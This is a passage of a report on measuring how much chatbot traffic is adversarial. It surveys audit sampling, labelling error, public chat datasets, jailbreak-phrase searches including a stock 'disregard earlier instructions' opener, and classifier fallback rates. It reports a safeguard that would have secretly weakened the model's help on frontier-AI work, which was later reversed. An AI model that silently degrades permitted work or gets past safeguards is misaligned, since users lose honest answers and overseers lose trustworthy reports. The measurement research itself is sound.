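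Companies can measure shares well below 1% if they label enough items. Meta reports in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 were of adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% were of violent and graphic content. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar figure for views of YouTube videos that broke any of the site's rules, excluding spam. This share was 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

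YouTube needs many labels to estimate the share of views that break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned, reports that people review a sample of about 4,000 views a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year. A classifier sorts videos into four levels of risk, and videos without a score yet form a fifth group. In Barnett's made-up example, 0.2% of views broke the rules. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views but only about half of the sample, while the highest-risk group had 1% of the views and 6.4% of the sample.

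The daily estimate in Barnett's example has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size, so sorting by risk removes about a quarter of the error. Splitting the scored videos into eight groups instead of four would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.052 points. The gains are modest because the lowest-risk group, where violations are hardest to find, still contains a fifth of them. Averaging over many days helps more, and YouTube's estimate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 points. Barnett endorsed the method but did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviews.

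The companies also publish numbers that are easy to mistake for prevalence. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before users reported it, up from 23.6%, but cautioned that this percentage did not show what the company was missing. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) observes that a platform may remove more hate speech because there is more of it, because the platform moderates more, or because the rules have changed. An increase in the number of accounts an AI company bans is ambiguous in the same way.

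Meta's *precision metric* is the fraction of the content Meta acted on that had broken its rules. Meta estimates this fraction by reviewing a sample of that content, and the estimate for Facebook in mid-2026 was about 91%. Like an audit of only flagged conversations, this method measures wrongful removals but not missed violations.

Prevalence figures can also change when the content does not. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and new procedures for the people who label the samples. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. A developer who tracked the adversarial share over several years would have to keep old samples and relabel them whenever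 the definition changed.

An AI developer can copy the sampling method but has to measure something different. Prevalence on Facebook measures harmful content that got past the company's defences and reached someone, so its closest counterpart is the overall failure rate, r. To estimate the adversarial share, w, the developer also has to count the attempts that the model refused. Its reviewers have to judge what a user was trying to do, whereas Facebook's reviewers decide whether a picture breaks a written rule.

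### Who labels the sample, and whether they agree

In the invented audit, reviewers found 2 adversarial conversations among 5,000 unflagged ones. If they had also mislabelled one ordinary conversation in a thousand as adversarial, they would have reported about five more, adding nearly 1,000 conversations to an estimate that should have been about 400. So a developer should have several people check every adversarial label from the unflagged group. At Pinterest, when an estimate rises unexpectedly, experts review the individual violations that contribute most to it.

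These second checks don't catch attacks that the first reviewer overlooked, because nobody looks again at a conversation labelled as ordinary. Reviewers also shouldn't know which conversations the detector flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing people the model's verdict on the labelling form biased their labels towards it.

Language models can do much of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that a model labels about 100 times as many items as human reviewers and cuts the cost by about 95%. But some models miss more than others. On one of Pinterest's policies, their sensitivity ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the measured share even if the true share stayed the same. A single human reviewer is also an imperfect standard,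 since the majority vote of three people had a sensitivity about 3 points higher.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelling model's false positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured rate. A detector that flags 1% of traffic and has a false positive rate of 0.8% is far over that limit.

Lee and colleagues assume that human labellers agree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. This is reasonable for judging whether a maths answer is correct, but less so for judging intent, which is often unclear from the text of a request. OpenAI met a similar difficulty with its voice models. According to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a test set of recordings from real users often included ambiguous or borderline context, as well as persistent attempts to steer the model towards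 unsafe output.

Suppose all the reviewers agree on only 60 of the 100 adversarial conversations in the flagged sample and 1 of the 2 in the unflagged sample. Counting only those gives an estimate of about 1,400 conversations, or 0.14%. Counting every conversation that at least one reviewer considered adversarial gives the original 0.24%. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together. The developer could publish both, or calculate the forecast with each and check whether the difference would change the decision to release the model.

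### Counting accounts instead of conversations

One reason to count accounts is that reviewers who disagree about a single message may agree once they have read everything else the user sent that week. Another is that a few busy accounts can produce most of the adversarial conversations.

Suppose the million conversations came from 200,000 accounts. Of the 2,400 adversarial conversations, 400 came from hobbyists who each had one, and 2,000 came from one operator who had 10 on each of 200 accounts. The adversarial share is then 0.24% of conversations and 0.30% of accounts. If the developer links the operator's accounts and counts them as one user, the share is 0.20% of users. The next table shows what happens when the operator spreads the same 2,000 conversations over 1,000 accounts.

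| Unit of counting | 200 operator accounts | 1,000 operator accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Accounts | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| Users, after linking accounts | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The operator sent no more messages than before, but the share of accounts more than doubled. People who open thousands of accounts can raise or lower this share at will. A developer can only correct for this by working out which accounts belong to the same operator. The share of linked users is more stable but, like any share of accounts, it can't be used to weight failures per conversation.

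A random sample of conversations also over-represents accounts with many conversations. An account with 50 conversations is 50 times as likely to appear as an account with one. To estimate the adversarial share of accounts, the developer can draw accounts at random and then read some or all of each one's conversations. Dobi and colleagues outline a similar two-stage design to estimate how many Pinterest users see at least one violation in a day, but leave the details to future work. If reviewers read only a few conversations from each account, they will miss some users who attacked the model once among many ordinary conversations.

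The detector's error rates change with the unit too. With a false positive rate of 0.8% per conversation, an ordinary account with 20 conversations would have about a 15% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. A developer who called an account adversarial after a single flag would count many innocent users. The sensitivity and the false positive rate must therefore use the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* acknowledges such a mismatch in its own calculation, which combined a sensitivity measured per type of failure with a flag rate measured per turn, and treats the result as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

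Even when a developer counts conversations rather than accounts, the margin of error depends on how those conversations are spread across accounts. If both adversarial conversations in the unflagged sample came from the same person, they are weaker evidence than two from different people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs to calculate its ranges, and a developer could likewise resample whole accounts.

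### Grouping conversations by topic and pattern

To link accounts, a developer has to notice that conversations from different accounts are similar, which is hard for reviewers who read them one at a time. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to find such patterns without staff reading the raw conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar summaries with a standard clustering method. Another model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

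Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive about harmful material, both when generating the conversations and when summarising them, and partly because some categories overlapped. People who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the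 summaries accurate.

These results are good enough for finding out what people use Claude for, but not for measuring a share of 0.24%. Clio's 6% error rate on ordinary conversations is 25 times that share. Most of those errors presumably replace one harmless topic with another, but if Clio put just 1% of ordinary conversations into clusters about harmful requests, they would outnumber the adversarial ones four to one. The categories also describe what a conversation is about, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio can't definitively establish what the user intended.

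Clio is more useful for finding where a detector fails. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the fraction that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

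Some conversations in those clusters may not have broken a rule, so 31% isn't a measured sensitivity. If the developer used it in place of 80% in the earlier example, the estimated adversarial share would rise from 0.25% to 0.66%. A single sensitivity figure is an average over many kinds of adversarial traffic, and it becomes inaccurate when the mix changes. A developer could instead use the clusters as groups in an audit and have reviewers read more conversations from those where the ratings and the flags disagree.

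However, the ratings come from a model, and Tamkin and colleagues treated them as correct when comparing them with the flags. They had checked the model's ratings against their own on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. The model and the people therefore ranked conversations similarly, but they might still draw the line between adversarial and ordinary in different places. The comparison also won't reveal a kind of attack that both the classifiers and the rating model miss.

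Clio can't find rare behaviour either. A single attempt at extreme misuse doesn't form a cluster, and to protect privacy in general use, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this filter off and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

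### Traffic that nobody may read

Privacy is an obstacle to auditing unflagged traffic. To find 2 adversarial conversations among 5,000, reviewers would have to read 4,998 ordinary ones, many of which might contain medical, financial or family details. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of 5,000 sampled raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group.

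To spare reviewers most of this reading, a developer can have a language model read the sample first and show them only the conversations it marks. This protects ordinary users' privacy and makes a large sample affordable. But the model is a second detector, and the developer can't know how many attacks it missed unless people also read some of the conversations it didn't mark.

Developers can't inspect some traffic at all. The published Clio results cover only individual users of the Claude.ai website, not business customers or people who reached Claude through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety purposes, but it excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it from retaining their data. These customers may well be less hostile than the average user, but a developer can't check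 that without inspecting their traffic.

Suppose a developer can inspect 80% of conversations and estimates an adversarial share of 0.24% among them. If the share in the remaining 20% is between zero and 1%, the overall share is between 0.19% and 0.39%. Auditing more of the visible traffic won't narrow this range. The developer could run a detector on the hidden traffic and keep only the number of flags, but would have to correct that number using error rates measured on other customers.

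Using only data that users agree to share can also bias the estimate. For the tests in the GPT-Live card that used real recordings, OpenAI took audio only from people who had chosen to share it to help improve its models. OpenAI picked difficult cases from these recordings, but even a random sample could give too low an adversarial share, because people who plan to misuse a model are presumably less willing to let the company keep recordings of the misuse.

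## How much of the public chat logs is adversarial?

Outside researchers can rarely read a developer's traffic, so most of them study chat logs that users agreed to make public. Their figures range from 0.35% to about 32%, largely because the studies measure different things. Most count toxic text (insulting, hateful, violent or sexually explicit), whether or not the user was trying to get past a safeguard. The figure closest to an adversarial share is probably 1.75%, the fraction of opening messages that researchers labelled as jailbreaks in two weeks of traffic to one website in spring 2023.

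### The three main datasets

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of a million conversations from a website where anyone could chat with 25 different models for free and without registering. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and came from 210,479 IP addresses. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, flagged at least one message, from either the user or the model, in 54,427 conversations (5.4%). Of the flagged conversations, 62% involved sexual content.

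Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" if the tool flagged any of the user's messages, so simply asking for an erotic story counts. The share of attempts was 2.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.2% for the open model Vicuna-13B and 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B. Neither Vicuna model had safety training, so differences in safeguards are unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap between them. A few heavy users or automated scripts might explain it, since the researchers did not remove duplicates and suspected that scripts had submitted some prompts in batches.

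For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one of the two flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true rate is probably closer to 10.46% than to 3.73%. The moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual.

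A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, followed in 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public version has 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, about 32% of the total. This figure isn't comparable with the 10.46% from the first release, which is a share of messages, because one toxic message can make a long conversation count as toxic. The removal also means that anyone looking for adversarial users in the public version is missing the third of conversations most likely to include them.

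In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled jailbreaks separately from toxicity. They took 10,166 opening messages, mostly in English, that visitors sent to Vicuna between March 30 and April 12, 2023. An automatic tool first set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic. In a trial, it wrongly set aside one of the 48 toxic messages. Four researchers labelled the rest and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked.

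They found that 7.10% of the messages were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which they define as deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content with text that may look harmless. (A blog post by Lin and colleagues gives 7.18% and 1.78% for the same number of messages.) The 1.75% is about 178 messages, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.5% to 2.0%. They count jailbreaks as a kind of toxic message, so about three-quarters of the toxic messages were not jailbreaks, and using the toxicity rate as the adversarial share would overestimate it about fourfold.

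The label still misses some adversarial users. It doesn't cover attempts to extract private data, for example. It also misses users who try a jailbreak only after a polite request is refused, because the dataset stops at the first message.

### Searching for jailbreaks by their wording

Labelling by hand is slow, so other researchers have searched for known phrases. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has 777,453 conversations and about 1.5 million user messages. Their list of jailbreak phrases matched 6,403 messages, or 0.43%. A language model classified 61 of a sample of 74 matches as jailbreak attempts, which lowers the estimate to 0.35%.

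ToxicChat's rate is five times as high, although both datasets come from the same group's website. One reason is that people can recognise a jailbreak that contains no stock phrase. The unit of counting also explains part of the difference. Phrases that pressure the model, including jailbreaks, appeared in 1.14% of first messages but only 0.53% of second ones, so a dataset of first messages will contain a higher proportion of them.

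Zeng and colleagues corrected for false matches but not for jailbreaks that their phrase list missed. To check for missed cases, one of them read 29 messages that neither the list nor OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and found 4 that contained some kind of mistreatment, a broad category that includes insults and requests for toxic content as well as jailbreaks. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the two detectors would have missed more than twice as many cases of mistreatment as they flagged. An estimate from 29 messages is very rough, but it is a reason to treat 0.35% as a lower limit.

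Many of the matches were copies. The 6,403 messages contained 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounted for 191 messages. A developer forecasting a failure rate should keep the copies, because the model has to answer each one. But a count that includes copies is a poor measure of how many different attacks are in circulation. Treating the copies as independent also understates the uncertainty, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are too narrow for this reason.

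Zhao and colleagues used a similar method to search WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found 9,845 occurrences. That is 0.37% of user messages if each was a separate message, or 0.95% of conversations if each was in a separate conversation. The user counts for the seven prompts add up to 1,297, so at most about 0.6% of IP addresses used any of them. The most common prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each. These figures are also lower limits on adversarial use, because they count only those seven prompts.

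A phrase list that works on one dataset can fail badly on another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) lists the most common templates in WildChat-4.8M. Two of them open by telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, using a stock phrase that Zeng and colleagues searched for as a sign of jailbreaking. One template then asks for descriptions of films in Russian, and the other asks whether a text is a job description. Together they account for 58,640 conversations, or 1.8% of the public dataset. A search for that phrase would wrongly count all of them as jailbreaks, and these false positives alone would exceed the hand-labelled jailbreak rate in ToxicChat.

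Toxicity classifiers can miss jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may contain nothing toxic. When Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their test messages, it caught only 10.5% of the jailbreaks. The tool also flags many messages that aren't attacks on the model. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the tool had flagged for harassment or hate and that their phrase list had not matched. The user directed the hostility at the model in only 8.1% of them. In most of the others, the user asked the model to write something toxic, such as a racist joke.

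The next table puts the main figures side by side.

| Dataset | What the figure counts | Unit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Flagged by OpenAI's tool, user or model | Conversations | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | User messages | 3.65% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Jailbreak phrases, less false matches | User messages | 0.35% |
| WildChat | Toxic according to either tool | User messages | 10.46% |
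| WildChat | Toxic according to both tools | User messages | 3.73% |
| WildChat-4.8M | Removed as toxic | Conversations | about 32% |
| ToxicChat | Toxic | First messages | 7.10% |
| ToxicChat | Jailbreaks | First messages | 1.75% |

### Two million conversations in one pool

Creo and colleagues combined six datasets into a pool of 2,224,629 conversations. In 73,941 of them (3.3%), the user was toxic and the model was not, which they call an unsuccessful jailbreak. In another 36,288 (1.6%), both were toxic, which they call a successful one. Together these make up 5.0% of the pool, but that figure is not the adversarial share of two million real conversations.

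The adversarial share is hard to determine mainly because the label measures toxicity and not intent. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's toxicity score was above 0.5, and a different threshold would give a different total. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted a message as toxic if its Detoxify score was above 0.1, so they would have flagged many messages that Creo and colleagues treated as normal.

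The mix of sources is also arbitrary. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supply 89% of the pool, so the total mostly describes those two websites. Another 78,449 conversations come from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where people came to test the models' defences. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from these events and from ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and most were not jailbreak attempts. Many were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the model could do, which the researchers think were probably preparation for a later attempt. A reviewer who knew where the DEF CON conversations came from might count all of them as adversarial, while a classifier based on toxicity scores would treat most of them as ordinary use.

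Creo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether breaking a model takes more complex language than using it normally. They sampled 103,981 conversations and compared the three groups on 12 measures, including length, vocabulary variety, readability, and how easily a computer could compress or predict the text. For each comparison they calculated Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and they treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

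Of the 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The other three showed small differences, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was in word count, with a delta of 0.20, which means that the user's text was longer in a jailbreak than in a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Jailbreaks also had a slightly less varied vocabulary and scored slightly lower on a measure based on compression. Conversations from specialist communities were hardly more complex than those from general chatbots, and some of the largest differences were between the two DEF CON events. Creo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of human-written jailbreaks has a practical limit, though they acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks that ordinary users then copy.

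Possible labelling errors weaken this conclusion. Suppose only a quarter of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks really were, as with the toxic messages in ToxicChat, and the rest were as complex as normal ones. A large true delta of 0.56 would then appear as 0.14 and count as negligible. The study is good evidence that toxic conversations are about as complex as others, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

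Other collections are even less useful for estimating prevalence. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, so 17% of the dataset is adversarial. But they chose that mix to test detectors, and they took most of the jailbreaks and ordinary requests from different sources. The jailbreaks came from collections of known jailbreaks, and WildChat supplied ordinary requests. They describe WildChat as limited to benign chats, although Zhao and colleagues had found thousands of copies of jailbreak prompts in it. Piet and colleagues say they would rather have tested their detectors on a provider's own traffic, but that privacy restrictions prevented this.

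### Why one website's share doesn't apply to another

Even with the same detector, the rates differ widely between datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. The ShareGPT rate is low even though the site invited users to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations. Users chose what to post there, and presumably few wanted to share sexual content.

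WildChat's users didn't need an account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. Links to the service also spread on Reddit forums, whose members may be overrepresented. A free service without accounts also suits users who expect to break the rules, because they have no account to lose.

Asking for consent may have the opposite effect, by deterring people who plan serious misuse. WildChat's users had to accept the terms twice, the second time agreeing specifically to publication. The public logs therefore probably have a higher share of casual rule-breakers and a lower share of serious ones than a commercial service does. If so, estimates based on these logs could be too high for sexual content and too low for organised crime, and a single correction factor wouldn't fix both.

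Users also sort themselves by model. Zeng and colleagues measured how often a user's first message, sent before the model had replied, contained harassment or hate. Across 24 models on the LMSYS website, the rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. After they removed duplicate openings, the highest rate was still about 15 times the lowest. In later messages, the range was much narrower, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the variation therefore came from which users chose a model or what they expected of it, not from how it behaved. So a developer can't safely apply a prevalence weight from one model's logs to another model, even on the same website in the same months.

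Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 that included the full histories of about 12,000 users. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. The comparison used the public version of WildChat, which leaves out the toxic conversations, so it doesn't measure the difference in adversarial share. But two services that differ this much in ordinary use are unlikely to have the same proportion of hostile users. Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating WildChat as typical.

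### A few users with thousands of conversations

A small number of people can supply much of a public log. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release and found that over a third involved writing fiction, including role-play and erotica. About 2% of the users in this fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. Some users asked for variations of the same story for months.

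This matters for the adversarial share because most of the toxic messages in WildChat are sexual, and many of them are likely to be in fiction. If heavy users also dominate that part of the data, the toxicity rate mostly reflects the tastes of a few thousand people and could change noticeably if some of them left. In a hypothetical log of a million conversations, 5% are toxic and one user supplies 10,000 of those. Without that user, the rate would be about 4%. That drop of about one percentage point is larger than the total share of jailbreak phrases in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

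Something similar occurs in WildChat-4.8M. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes preparing this data to train a model that imitates users. The researchers started with the version that already excluded toxic conversations, then removed every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from a particular video game, to get rid of one prolific user's output. They also removed many attempts to get round the chat service's restrictions. These restrictions appear to have limited how the service could be used, rather than guarded against harmful content, so it isn't clear that the people trying to get round them were adversarial in the sense that matters for a failure rate.

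Hicke and Tomlinson give a rougher measure for the whole public release. They excluded 3,099 IP addresses that had an unusually large number of conversations or appeared in several countries, states or languages. These were fewer than 0.2% of all addresses but had about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the total. Some were probably shared by many people, such as those at a university or company, and others may have been used by programs. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M began with a long template that appeared at least 100 times. The most common template accounted for 200,698 conversations.

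IP addresses are also a poor substitute for accounts because one person may use several. After the exclusions, 1.83 million addresses had 2.52 million conversations, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. Some of these apparent one-time visitors must be the same people on a different network. Nobody can therefore reliably calculate the share of WildChat users who are adversarial, and LMSYS-Chat-1M was released without user identifiers.

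### Newer logs and logs of agents

Most of these conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with models such as Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat-4.8M continues to July 2025, but its later months contain so many templates that Hicke and Tomlinson based their main analysis on conversations before September 2024. Jailbreaks that circulated in 2023 may fail on current models, and people who only wanted to see whether a chatbot would swear may have lost interest. Current models can also do things that Vicuna could not, such as breaking into a company's network, and these abilities attract different users.

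*ShareChat* (2025) presents a newer dataset of real chatbot conversations and analyses their topics, what users wanted and whether they got a complete answer. Most of the recent growth, however, has been in logs of coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had turned on a tool that publishes their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of that data with logs that other developers had saved in public code repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions between September 2024 and April 2026. The largest collection, *AgentLogs* (2026), has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent.

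These datasets are large and recent, but they are a poor place to look for attackers. Every session is attached to a public software project, usually under the name of the person or organisation that runs it. Someone using an agent to write malware is unlikely to save the log there. Anthropic has banned cyberattackers for misusing its coding agent, so we know such users exist, and finding none in the GitHub logs would only show that they don't publish their work.

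*Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Ten of its 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the posts and comments that the researchers classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. One of the ten mostly repeated nearly identical text. The study did not cover user requests to a model, but if agents sent requests in the same pattern, the adversarial share of a model's traffic could depend on whether a few programs were running in a given week.

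## What have developers disclosed about their own traffic?

Developers can directly study traffic that outside researchers have to infer from public logs. Anthropic's published figures on its own traffic mostly count how often a safety classifier intervened. Such a count can set an upper limit on the adversarial share, but only for the kinds of misuse the classifier is designed to detect, and only if it misses few attacks.

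### How often Fable 5 hands over to another model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of vetted partners. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one of them triggers in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's launch post said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

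Most people in those sessions were probably not attacking anything. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the classifiers trigger on topics. At launch, Fable fell back on most questions about biology and chemistry, regardless of who asked. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch post that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

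The 5% is more useful as an upper limit on misuse in the fields that the classifiers cover. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade them, so the flagged requests should include nearly all openly malicious ones of that kind. Disguised requests are less certain to be flagged, since the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a widely applicable jailbreak during a brief test. The limit doesn't cover users who want sexual or hateful text, because these classifiers don't screen for it.

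Anthropic published the 5% figure on launch day and attributed it to early data, so the figure can't reflect how the public used Fable 5. The data presumably came from customers with early access, or from running the classifiers on traffic to other models. Neither source would include the people who try to break the new model on release day.

A disclosed rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a session can range from little more than one request in a chat box to an agent's eight-hour job. Suppose that a typical session has 20 requests and that 5% of sessions trigger a safeguard. If requests triggered safeguards independently, about 0.26% of requests would do so, and an agent session with 200 requests would have a 40% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, these requests probably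 cluster in certain users' sessions, so this calculation exaggerates the difference between the session and request rates. But a developer who used 5% to weight failures per request could still be wrong by a factor of almost 20.

### Fallbacks when nobody is attacking

Benchmarks are a good check on the fallback rate because the people who run them aren't trying to misuse the model. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks. On one software benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate was 100%. Both rates are higher than the one in Anthropic's early traffic, even though none of the tasks came from adversarial users. Benchmarks contain more advanced science and programming than ordinary use, so 8% isn't the false positive rate in deployment, but it does show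 that a fallback rate of a few percent can occur without any attackers.

The next version had a similar problem. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again the same model with different safeguards, and published benchmark scores for both. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, although paddo, a developer, reads the tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity. When the safeguards trigger, a weaker model takes over, which lowers the score only if that model fails a task Fable would have completed. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they must have triggered on at least 5% of attempts, and probably on many more.

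An attack can still succeed after a fallback. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo notes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A developer who assumed flagged sessions can't end in a failure would forecast too low a failure rate.

### An estimate of 0.03%

The original system card for Fable 5 described another safeguard, which applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective at these tasks without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card's estimate that this would affect "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

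This was a forecast of how often the safeguard would act. The quoted passage doesn't define "traffic", which could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text processed. The effect on the organisations concerned also depends on how much they use Claude. If they sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for at most 0.1% of the total, and the safeguard would affect at least 30% of what they sent. If they sent 50 times the average, which is plausible for companies that build AI, they would account for up to 5% of the total, and the safeguard might affect as little as 0.6% of what they sent.

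In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agreed that the safeguard would affect only a small percentage of users, but objected that those users include the people who study and build models outside the leading companies. He wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work. Fortune (2026) reported a broader objection, that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers also worried that hidden limits would distort their tests of the model.

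The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the estimate. A researcher who got a poor answer about training code couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it. The number of people with reason to doubt their answers could therefore have been much larger than the 0.03% estimate implies.

Within two days Anthropic apologized and decided that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do. The revised description of the safeguard contains no estimate. In the revised card, Anthropic says it put the classifiers' coverage first to launch sooner and would improve their precision afterwards.

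The old estimate may not apply to the new safeguard. WinBuzzer reported that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve. A visible fallback shows users which requests trigger the classifier, so a developer may have to block a wider range of requests to keep attackers from working out exactly what it allows. The flag rate could then rise well above 0.03% even if the same people asked the same questions.

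### Refusals by Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more precise figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name refers to the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate their training data. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version refused an additional 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system's use was limited by this rate and the extra computation it required.

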